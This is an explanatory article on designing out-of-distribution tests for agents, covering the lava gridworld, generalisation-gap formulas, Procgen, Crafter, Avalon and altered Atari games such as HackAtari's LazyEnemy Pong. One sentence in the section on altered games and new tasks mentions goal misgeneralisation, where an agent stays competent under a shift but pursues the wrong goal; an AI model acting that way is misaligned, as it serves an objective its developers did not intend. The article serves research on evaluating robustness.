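# Building Out-of-Distribution Tests for Agents with New Reasoning Puzzles and Altered Games

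## What it means to test an agent outside its training distribution

An out-of-distribution test measures how an agent performs in situations that its training did not cover. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. It may be a small neural network steering a figure through a maze, or a large language model playing a game in text. The environment is the game or task, including its rules, observations and goal. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Its training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. Many game-playing agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

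Researchers long tested reinforcement learning agents in the same environment they were trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) names the Atari video games and the MuJoCo physics simulator as benchmarks of this kind, and links the practice to policies that fail on slightly adjusted levels or even on a new random seed. An agent could score well on such a benchmark without learning the task in general, because it may have learned only the level it trained on.

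### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that presents a set of toy environments for safety research, includes one of the smallest tests that can distinguish the two. A gridworld is a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell left, right, up or down at each step. In the paper's lava world, the agent has to get from a start cell to a goal cell on the other side of a lake of lava, which has a "bridge" across it. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point for every step, so an agent that arrives in ten steps scores 40. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single layout. For the test, the bridge moves one cell up or down at random.

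Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. On the test layout, the average return (the total reward over an episode) was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The second behavior is odder, because an agent that simply replayed its old route would not do that. The unfamiliar input seems to have made the policy's output more or less arbitrary.

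The agents received the whole grid as a matrix of numbers, so they could observe the lava's new position. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would have avoided it. One senses where the lava is and steers around it, and the other takes the path farthest from the lava in the training layout, so it stays safe if the lava moves slightly. But the lava never moved during training, so a memorised sequence of moves earned as much reward as a policy that checked where the lava was. The bridge's fixed position was a shortcut, a cue that indicated the right action in training but was not essential to the task.

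They also note that if the agents had trained on many variants of the lava world, the shifted bridge would have been just one more variant and would not have demanded strong generalisation. So whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the training as much as on the test.

Testing outside the training distribution matters for safety because a system may fail in a new situation without any sign that it is failing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of speech recognition trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. It also describes a cleaning robot that has found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors and then uses them in an office. An agent's errors are actions, and some actions are much worse than others. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*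 (2019), which also used lava gridworlds, therefore measured the share of worlds the agent solved separately from the share in which it stepped on the lava. It treated running out of time as an acceptable failure, unlike stepping on the lava. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) links distribution shift to a wider range of safety problems. It pairs specific causes of shift with specific safety problems and argues that methods for one can often be used for the other.

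### Contexts, expected return and the generalisation gap

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent faces in training and those it faces at test. Measuring its effect requires a way to describe many versions of an environment at once. The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds a hidden static parameter, the context, that affects the dynamics and rewards. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device.

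Kirk and colleagues describe tests using a later version of the idea, in which a context c is the seed, level number or list of settings that determines a particular level. The context stays constant within an episode, and the agent may or may not be able to observe it. Everything about the level can depend on c except the set of available actions. In the lava world, c is the position of the bridge.

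Write R(π, c) for the average return of a policy π in context c, and p(c) for the probability of that context. Over a set of contexts C, the expected return is

J(π, C) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c), summed over every c in C,

with the probabilities rescaled so that they add up to 1 within C. The generalisation gap is then the difference between the training contexts and the held-out ones:

Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

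Here are three hypothetical agents in the lava world, with invented returns. The training set has one context, and the test set has two equally likely contexts.

| Agent | Training layout | Bridge up | Bridge down | J(test) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a learned route | 42 | −70 | −80 | −75 | 117 |
| Steers by the lava | 40 | 38 | 36 | 37 | 3 |
| Pushes against a wall for 100 steps | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

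Kirk and colleagues warn that a useless agent can have the best generalization gap, because a policy that acts at random will tend to score about the same in training and testing. The gap can also mislead when the test levels are easier than the training levels, and its size means little if the two sets of levels use different reward scales. They recommend looking first at performance on the test contexts and reporting the gap beside it. The gap is useful when two agents have nearly equal test scores, or when somebody needs assurance that performance after deployment will not fall far below training performance.

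### What can change

It helps to sort shifts by what the test builder changes. The examples below are again variations on the lava world.

| Kind of shift | Example | Part of the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The lava is blue instead of red | Observation function |
| Layout | The bridge is one cell higher | Starting state |
| Dynamics | The agent sometimes slips sideways | Transition function |
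| Rules | Stepping on a new tile turns lava into rock | Transition function, sometimes reward |
| Goal | The agent must collect a coin and can ignore the old goal cell | Reward function |

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar list by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

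p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The environment is in state s, the agent gets observation o and takes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and returns reward r. Each of these steps contributes a factor to the joint probability, and each factor can change on its own. The action factor covers changes on the agent's side, such as running its network at lower numerical precision, and most test sets do not vary it. Rules and dynamics share a factor, but test builders still have reason to distinguish them, because a slippery floor usually requires the agent to follow its old plan more carefully, while a new rule may require a different plan.

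These categories can overlap. In the table, moving the bridge counts as a change of layout. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which adapts the same world for language models, describes it as a test under changed dynamics. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how the state is defined. If the state includes the whole grid, moving the bridge changes the starting state, but if the state is only the agent's position, the same move changes what happens when the agent steps up from a given cell. It is therefore safest to say concretely what moved.

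Motion within a game is different from a distribution shift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule. The screen changes constantly, but there is no shift because the process that generates the screens has not changed. Replacing the rule with random moves, or with moves of two cells, would cause a shift.

Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to others. Wibowo and colleagues found, both in published benchmarks and in their own gridworld experiments with three algorithms, that the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and that no method was best under every change. The available test environments also covered these changes unevenly, at least in 2021. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 could vary the state (roughly, the layout), 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the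 dynamics. None varied the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute the imbalance mostly to the work involved. Rearranging or repainting objects is easier than writing a simulator with adjustable physics, and changing the goal also requires some way to tell the agent its new task. When an older paper reports that an agent "generalises", it probably means to new layouts and appearances.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

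People use "generalisation" to describe three kinds of test. In the first, the agent meets new levels from the same source as its training levels. In the second, it faces a real distribution shift with only what it already knows. In the third, it has to learn something during the test.

The mildest test uses new samples from the training distribution. The usual example is Procgen, a suite of arcade games from OpenAI that generates its own levels. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels drawn from the generator's full range, most of which it has not seen. Its score on these levels can expose memorisation. Kirk and colleagues think the held-out levels test for little else if training has already covered nearly everything the generator can produce, but they would still make this the default way to evaluate any reinforcement-learning agent. In Leike's lava world, by contrast,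 the designers chose a change that training had never included.

That second demand is zero-shot robustness, which means maintaining performance under a shift without further learning. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) distinguish interpolation, where the test settings resemble those in training, from extrapolation, where they differ, and their experiments confirmed that extrapolation is harder. They also compared two remedies. EPOpt trains on the environments where the agent does worst, aiming for a policy that works well in all of them. RL² gives the agent a memory of its recent moves and rewards so that it can work out which version of the environment it is in. To their surprise, the plain algorithms mostly generalised better than either.

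RL² is an attempt to meet the third demand, adaptation during the test, which requires the agent to work out new rules or goals from its experience in the test. Suppose the goal cell in the lava world moved and nothing on the grid marked its new location. No policy, however robust, could go straight there. The agent's first few attempts would be exploration, so a fair score would have to measure how quickly it found the goal, rather than count those attempts as a lack of robustness.

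Researchers draw the line between robustness and adaptation in different places. Kirk and colleagues count a policy that adjusts within a single episode as zero-shot, provided it had no training on the test level and no data from it beforehand. Wibowo and colleagues call it adaptation whenever the agent learns task-specific behaviour from experience after the shift, even if its network weights stay fixed. Wibowo's usage fits language-model agents better because their weights normally stay fixed during a test while the record of earlier moves accumulates in the prompt. Under either usage, a result is hard to interpret unless the test's builder says how many attempts the agent gets and what it retains between them.

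### When nobody knows the training distribution

The lava-world agents were trained on one layout, so anyone can check that the test layout differs. A large language model is trained on an enormous body of text, most of which outsiders cannot inspect. That text may include the benchmark, discussions of it or thousands of similar puzzles, so a claim that a test is out-of-distribution for the model needs evidence.

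One response is to use a small model instead of a large one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for large models, trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so inserting one typo into each of a chosen share of the words produces text that is essentially absent from the model's training data. The share controls the size of the shift, which makes the experiment clean, though it tests only a toy model.

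Another response is to measure how much the test overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compared its unusual images with the training data of open-source models. It concluded, at 95% confidence, that the overlap was no more than 5% for at least 90% of those models. Nobody outside the company can measure this overlap for a closed model, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

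Indirect evidence sometimes suggests that a model has seen a type of task before. The ARC-AGI puzzles are small coloured grids, which a program can pass to a model as numbers. While verifying Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026, *ARC-AGI-3*) found that the model's reasoning used the correct colours for the numbers 3 and 6, although the prompt gave neither the benchmark's name nor the colour code. The Foundation infers that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training. This finding shows that the model knew the format. It doesn't establish whether the model had seen any particular hidden puzzle, but it undermines a claim that the whole type of task was new.

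Çağatan and Zhao tried to limit recognition by withholding the description of the task. They gave four models from 2025 the lava world as a text grid, with the list of actions but no goal or rules. The maximum score is about 40, but all four models had average scores below zero, from −54.67 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.54 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The same models scored close to the maximum on another text grid with water in place of lava, so a general inability to read such grids does not explain their low scores.

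These numbers are probably not the language-model version of Leike's result. The researchers had not trained these models on the original layout, so there is no training score to subtract and no known shift. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was level with the gap and moved upwards while still beneath a lava tile, a mistake that could happen on any layout. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the lava world with reinforcement learning, their scores rose steadily, and validation performance followed closely.

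The problem here is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, notes that a high score on a test of intelligence with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. An out-of-distribution test has to support two claims, that its situations lie outside the agent's training and that the change in situation explains the score. Neither claim is well supported for the untrained models in the lava world.

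### Altered games and new tasks

One of the two main ways to test an agent outside its training distribution is to alter a game it already knows, as Leike and colleagues did and as others have done with Atari games. The test builder knows exactly what changed and can easily compute the generalisation gap by comparing the same agent's performance on the original and altered versions. The reliability of this comparison depends on how well the builder knows what the agent trained on, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of the altered version as well as the original.

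The alternative is to write puzzles or games that nobody has seen, as the ARC-AGI series does. This suits agents with an unknown training history, and it can test adaptation in a way that changing a game's appearance cannot. But a new task has no earlier score to compare against, so builders usually compare the agent's score with that of people who are also seeing the task for the first time. They also need to check how new the task is, since a puzzle can be new in every detail and still closely resemble many that the model has practised on. Both kinds of test can miss some failures if the score records only whether the agent did well. Under a shift, an agent may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

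## Choosing the shift: parameter ranges and held-out levels

An agent that copes with a heavier load may still fall over on a slippery floor, so calling an agent "robust" means little without specifying the change it is robust to. The test builder lists the features of the environment that could change, such as friction, the number of enemies in a game, or the background image, and treats each as a parameter with a range of possible values. A context is one choice of value for every parameter. The builder then chooses which contexts the agent trains on and which it sees only in the test.

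Some parameters, such as friction, have a natural order, so a test can set them above or below the values seen in training. Others, such as the background picture, have no order and can only be familiar or new.

### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues explain the possible splits with a simulated world that has adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The two never drop together. That leaves several kinds of test setting:

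| Friction | Gravity | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination of familiar values |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

If a parameter is ordered, a builder can also leave a gap in the training range and test inside it. For example, a builder could train an agent on friction values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, then test it at 0.75.

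New combinations are easy to overlook because each value is familiar, but the agent has had no chance to learn how to move when the floor is slippery and gravity is weak. Kirk and colleagues also describe these combinations as lying inside the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all. Their own example doesn't fit that definition. The hull there is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it excludes the setting where both are 0.5. It is simpler to check whether each value, taken separately, appeared in training.

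The survey roughly ranks these shifts by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered parameter is probably easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered values, then extrapolation along an ordered parameter. Extrapolation to a new unordered value, such as an unfamiliar type of enemy, is hardest. A test also gets harder as more parameters leave their training range, and easier if training covered a wider range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a policy from standard reinforcement learning to act correctly on entirely unseen values. An agent would need something more, such as prior knowledge from related environments or a way to adapt during the test. A builder who chooses this kind of shift should therefore be able to say what information a successful agent could use.

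### The default, random and extreme sets

Packer and colleagues made an early template for such splits from six simulated control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. MountainCar requires it to get a car up a hill, Acrobot to swing up a two-link pendulum and Pendulum to hold a single one vertical. HalfCheetah and Hopper are walking robots with two legs and one leg. Each task has two or three adjustable physical parameters and comes in three versions. The default version (D) fixes every parameter at its usual value. The random version (R) draws each one from an interval around that value at the start of every episode, and the extreme version (E) draws from the intervals on either side of R. These are the settings for HalfCheetah:

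| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Training on each version and testing on each gives nine pairings, which the paper labels with two letters, with the training version first. DD is the old practice of testing an agent in the same settings it trained on. RR measures interpolation. DR, DE and RE test outside the training settings, and the paper uses their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) as a single extrapolation score.

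The scores are success rates over 1,000 test episodes, with a fixed definition of success for each task, such as walking 20 metres. This avoids one problem with comparing rewards: a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, even if it walks the same distance.

The table below gives average success rates, in per cent, over the six tasks. A2C and PPO are the plain algorithms, EPOpt trains for the worst case, and RL² has memory.

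| Method | Default (DD) | Interpolation (RR) | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

Varying the parameters in training was enough for A2C and PPO to do fairly well on similar variations. EPOpt improved PPO on both interpolation and extrapolation, but plain A2C extrapolated best. EPOpt combined with A2C mostly failed to learn even the default tasks. Behind these averages, results differed widely between tasks. A2C on CartPole scored 100% on interpolation and 93.6% on extrapolation. PPO on Hopper scored 85.5% on the default version, 39.7% on interpolation and 10.4% on extrapolation.

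Some of this decline was by design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. That is a sensible way to calibrate a test, but it makes the size of the drop a poor measure of how fragile such agents are in general. The comparison between methods is more informative because the same ranges applied to all of them.

The combined extrapolation score also hides the effect of varied training. Suppose an agent trained on D scores 80% on R and 20% on E, while one trained on R scores 70% on E. The geometric mean of the three scores is about 48%, which doesn't show that varied training raised performance on the extreme version from 20% to 70%. It is better to report the score for each pairing separately.

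*GRAM* (2026), a framework for agents that face changed dynamics, still uses this basic division between scenarios seen in training and new ones outside the training distribution.

### Why most of the space is outside the training range

In the extreme version, every parameter is outside its random range at once, so a failure can't be traced to a particular one. Drawing test settings uniformly from the whole space has much the same drawback, which gets worse with more parameters.

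Suppose an environment has five independent parameters, and training covers 60% of the range of each. That may sound like good coverage. But a test setting is inside the training region only if all five values are, and for a uniform draw the probability of that is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078.

Training therefore covers about 8% of the space. The number of parameters outside their training range follows a binomial distribution with a probability of 0.4 for each:

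| Parameters outside their training range | Share of test draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 25.9% |
| 2 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

About two thirds of the draws change at least two things at once. An average over all of them would be hard to interpret, as two hypothetical agents show. Agent A fails whenever friction is outside its training range and otherwise succeeds. Agent B copes with any one or two unfamiliar values but fails with three or more.

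| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws from the whole space | 60% | 68% |
| Only friction outside its range | 0% | 100% |
| Only one of the other four outside its range | 100% | 100% |
| Three parameters outside, chosen at random | 40% | 0% |

Agents A and B have similar overall scores, but A struggles with changes in friction and B with several changes combined. Tests that change one parameter at a time would expose A's weakness but give B a perfect record, so the builder also needs tests that change several parameters at once.

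A practical design for five parameters starts with a test set inside the training region. Five more sets each move one parameter outside its training range and keep the other four within theirs. A few additional sets move chosen groups of parameters outside their ranges together. Ordered parameters may need separate tests at the low and high ends, because the two can differ in difficulty and an average over both could hide a failure at one of them. For example, Packer and colleagues point out that a very light, long pole is harder to balance.

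The 8% figure is based on drawing each parameter uniformly and independently. In real use, parameters often vary together and some values are rare, so the share of unfamiliar situations could be much larger or smaller.

### Levels made from a seed

Many games have too many details to list as parameters, so their designers write a generator, a program that builds a level from a random number called a seed. CoinRun, a platform game from OpenAI, and the 16 games of Procgen work this way. In Procgen, the seed can change a level's layout, its appearance and the starting positions of the things in it.

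These games let researchers measure the generalisation gap as a function of the number of training levels, n:

Gap(n) = J(πₙ, n training levels) − J(πₙ, all levels),

where πₙ is the policy trained on those n levels. Each additional level makes memorising routes less effective compared with learning the game, so the test score should rise and the gap should shrink. CoinRun's designers found a surprising amount of overfitting. For the later suite, OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* puts the requirement at 500 to 1,000 levels before agents can generalise to new ones, in every game.

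The usual training sets are no larger than the bottom of that range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives the standard protocol as 25 million steps on 200 levels in easy mode, or 200 million steps on 500 levels in hard mode. PPO shows a significant gap in all 16 games. The gap leaves room for improvement, which makes the benchmark useful for comparing training methods, but its size depends on the chosen n and means little unless n is known.

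Nearly every test level is new to the agent. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so with 500 training levels the chance that a random test level is one of them is about 1 in 8.6 million. Yet the test involves no distribution shift. The generator chooses layouts, backgrounds and enemies with the same probabilities for training levels as for test levels. It is like an exam with fresh questions from the same question bank. A student who memorised the practice answers will do badly, but the exam doesn't cover a new topic. (The coin in CoinRun normally sits at the far end of the level, and a separate experiment that moved it tested something quite different.)

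A seed also gives the researcher very little control. Kirk and colleagues point out that when a seed is the only input, the researcher's only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on. If the agent fails, the researcher can't tell whether the layout or the background caused the failure without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart.

Researchers still use this protocol. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained on 500 hard-mode levels in each of eight Procgen games and tested on the full distribution. To save running time, it trained for only 50 million steps, a quarter of the standard budget, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from full-length runs. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact protocol because even small differences in protocol can favour one method over another.

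### Holding out part of the generator

To create a real shift, the builder has to stop the generator from producing some kinds of level during training. The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* (ProcgenOOD) adds this option to the Procgen games. A researcher can withhold a share of the background images, enemy sprites, player sprites or levels of platforming difficulty. If a feature's values have an order, the researcher can withhold the top of the range to test extrapolation or the middle to test interpolation. Not every game supports every option, and two of the 16 support none.

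One of ProcgenOOD's example settings withholds about half the backgrounds in training but allows unlimited seeds, and therefore unlimited layouts, so a shortage of levels can't explain a failure on new backgrounds. The example then tests on the full distribution, where about half the levels still have familiar backgrounds. An agent that scored 80 on familiar backgrounds and 20 on new ones would average 50. If only a tenth of the backgrounds were withheld, it would average 74, and a severe failure would look like a small loss. Researchers should therefore report scores on familiar and withheld backgrounds separately. The project's documentation announces a paper but gives no results, so for now ProcgenOOD offers a way to make splits but no evidence of how agents handle them.

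Other versions of Procgen give researchers similar control. *C-Procgen* (2023) adds controllable contexts, and *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes backgrounds and levels in separate tests. One test uses the training levels with new backgrounds, and the other uses new levels with the training backgrounds.

Kirk and colleagues recommend this mixture of generated and controllable features for future benchmarks. The generator supplies enough variety to prevent memorisation, while the researcher controls the feature under test. They also advise using visually simple games when the shift isn't visual, because agents then need less computation to process images.

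### New colours and new numbers in Crafter

Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, applied such shifts to Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In each episode, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights enemies in a newly generated world. Its score combines the success rates for 22 achievements and gives extra weight to progress on rare ones.

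One set of variants changes the colour of common objects, including trees, cows and zombies. Each object has four versions. The test uses only the last three, and the researchers varied how often those three appeared in training. These are the scores for an agent with a memory network:

| Share of each test version in training | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 16% | 11.1 | 11.0 |
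| 8% | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 4% | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| 2% | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| 0% | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The training score barely moves while the test score falls by more than 40%. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown this decline. Much of it occurs while the agent still sees some of the test objects in training, so a split into "seen" and "unseen" can be too coarse. Builders should also record how often each value appeared. In the last row, according to Stanić and colleagues, the agent must rely on chance or on unchanged objects, such as water. This is consistent with the survey, which describes extrapolation to new unordered values as the hardest case.

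The other set of variants changes the number of objects:

| World | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (×4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Default | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Hard (×4) | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |

All 22 achievements remain possible in every version. A basic PPO agent trained in the easy world scored 14.6 there and 3.0 in the hard one. But a basic agent trained in the default world had a negative generalisation gap, scoring 10.3 there and 11.3 in the easy world, which has more wood and fewer zombies.

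### Separating novelty from difficulty

A change of colour leaves the game equally hard for an agent that knows the colours, but a change in the number of zombies does not. To tell the two effects apart, the builder needs a second agent that trained in the test world. Call the training world A and the test world B, and write π_A and π_B for agents trained in each. The gap then splits into two parts:

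J(π_A, A) − J(π_A, B) = [J(π_A, A) − J(π_B, B)] + [J(π_B, B) − J(π_A, B)].

The first bracket shows how much lower scores are in B even for an agent that trained there. The second shows how much lower an agent scores in B if it trained elsewhere instead of in B.

In the Crafter results, we can split the drop in score from the easy world to the default one into a part due to the harder world and a part due to the shift. The basic agent's score fell from 13.1 to 8.8, a gap of 4.3. The same kind of agent trained in the default world scored 10.3 there, so about 2.8 points of the gap reflect the harder world and only 1.5 reflect the shift. For an agent that pays attention to selected patches of the image, the score fell by 5.8, from 18.6 to 12.8, but its counterpart trained in the default world scored 11.1. There is therefore no sign that training in the easy world hurt this agent. It may even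 have helped, though the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. We can't split the large drop from the easy world to the hard one this way, because the table of pairings has no agent trained in the hard world.

The same check changes how to interpret results from a larger benchmark, *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), a three-dimensional survival game with 20 tasks. Sixteen are basic, such as climbing, throwing or building a bridge to reach food, and four require several of these skills in one world. The generator can also vary single features, such as the number of predators or the width of a gap. In one protocol, the agent trains only on the basic tasks and first sees the combined ones in the test. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average person scores 1, the agent with the longest training averaged 0.27 on the basic tasks and 0.04 on the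 combined ones.

Albrecht and colleagues also trained agents on all 20 tasks, and those agents did no better on the combined tasks than agents that had never seen them. The combined tasks were too hard for these methods even with training, so the low scores are not evidence that agents did worse because the combinations of familiar skills were new.

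## Altering the look and rules of an existing game

Procgen's designers could vary their games' parameters because they wrote the generators. Atari games are harder to alter because they are finished programs, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to run them, doesn't include their source code. Atari games are still good for testing because so many agents have trained on them. A researcher can take an agent that scores well, change one thing about its game and see whether it still does.

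There are four main ways to make the change.

| Method | What it can change | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in modes and difficulty settings | Whatever the original designers made optional, such as speeds, sprites and hidden objects | The researcher can't choose the changes |
| Replacing the background | The picture the agent receives | The rules and movements stay the same |
| Writing to the game's memory | Positions, speeds, colours and other stored values | The game's program stays the same and may undo the change |
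| Rewriting the game | Anything | The copy may differ from the original in unintended ways |

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) used the second method in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replacing the plain backgrounds of Atari games with natural video. The rules stay the same, and the game is no harder for a player who can ignore the background. But a busy video can make small objects, such as a ball, hard to see, so researchers should check that a person can still find them.

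Rewriting a game gives researchers the most freedom to alter it. Witty and colleagues (2018), for example, rewrote the Atari game Amidar with adjustable parameters. But a rewritten copy may differ slightly from the original in timing or graphics, and these differences can lower the score of an agent trained on the original. Researchers therefore have to run the agent on the unaltered copy too. If the agent scores 100 on the original, 65 on the unaltered copy and 60 on the altered copy, the deliberate change accounts for only 5 of the 40 points lost.

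### Atari's own variations

Many Atari cartridges came with a choice of modes and difficulty levels. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) proposed using them to test generalisation. In the Arcade Learning Environment, 48 games have more than one combination of mode and difficulty, for a total of 414 combinations. The console's hardware was so limited that the versions of a game couldn't differ much. Another advantage is that their designers made them to entertain people, not to confirm a theory about AI.

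Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward from each action, for 50 million frames on the default version of four games. They then tested it on other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each altered version for the same number of frames. These are some of the scores, averaged over five runs:

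| Game and change | Default version | Altered version | Trained on altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout: bricks are hidden until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: aliens are hidden until hit | 698.8 | 179.0 | 518.0 |
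| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

The last column helps separate novelty from difficulty, as with the Crafter results. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the score falls by 15.6 points when some cars change speed. Of these, 1.5 points are lost because the game is harder and 14.1 because of the shift. The paper's main text says that this mode has the same sprites as the default, but its list of modes compares it with the busier one. The score of 29.9 fits the main text better. In Space Invaders, moving the shields made the game slightly easier for an agent that trained with them that way, so the shift accounts for the whole loss.

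The result for Hero is much less clear. The score falls by almost 9,000 points, but an agent trained on the altered version scored only 1,425, so most of the fall comes from starting at a harder level. Farebrother and colleagues still suspect that the original agent memorised its route, because it could reach level 3 or 4 from the normal start yet barely scored on level 5, which adds very little that is new.

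With heavier traffic in Freeway, the DQN agent scored 0.2, while a policy that repeats the best single action throughout the game scored 5.0. A good rule for Freeway is to go up while avoiding cars, and even going up without avoiding cars would have scored more than the agent did.

The researchers also tested saved copies of the agent every 500,000 frames. With heavier traffic, its score first rose as it improved on the default game, then fell as training continued. This pattern, which a test only at the end of training would have missed, suggests that the agent first learned something useful in both versions and later replaced it with habits that worked only in the default game. Two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large network weights, raised the score in the version with changing speeds from 15.8 to 20.6. In Breakout, they lowered the score on hidden bricks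 from 43.4 to 31.0.

### Changing a game through its memory

Built-in modes are useful when one of them contains the right change. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers more choice by writing directly to the console's memory while the game runs. It presents 50 variations made this way across 16 games.

The method relies on earlier work that located the memory cells where each game stores the position, colour or visibility of its objects. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 to all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars travel in a column. A researcher can make a change once, when the game restarts, or repeat it at every step. The framework can also replace the reward, but a trained agent that no longer learns doesn't use the reward, so this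 only tests how well its old behaviour serves another goal.

Finding the right cell can take some trial and error. Pong stores the height of the enemy's paddle in cells 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect, and the game replaces the new value at the next step.

HackAtari's best-known change to Pong is "LazyEnemy". Normally the enemy's paddle follows the ball throughout the game. In the altered version, it stops after returning the ball and starts moving again only when the agent has hit the ball back. The software does this as follows:

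1. It keeps track of the ball's position and records the height of the enemy's paddle when that paddle hits the ball.
2. At each step, it checks which way the ball is travelling. The 2024 version compares the ball's current position with its previous one. The 2025 version reads the memory cell that holds the ball's speed.
3. If the ball is travelling towards the agent, the software writes the recorded height to the cell that controls the enemy's paddle. The paddle therefore stays still.
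4. Once the agent has returned the ball, the software stops overwriting that cell, and the enemy moves normally.

This should make Pong easier, because an enemy that stands still has less time to reach the next ball. But it also removes a cue that the agent could have used in training. Suppose the enemy hits the ball at height 40, and the ball bounces off a wall and reaches the agent's side at height 90. In the original game, the enemy's paddle follows the ball to about 90, but with LazyEnemy it stays at 40.

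| Policy | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the height of the ball | Moves to 90 and hits | Moves to 90 and hits |
| Match the height of the enemy's paddle | Moves to about 90 and hits | Moves to 40 and misses |

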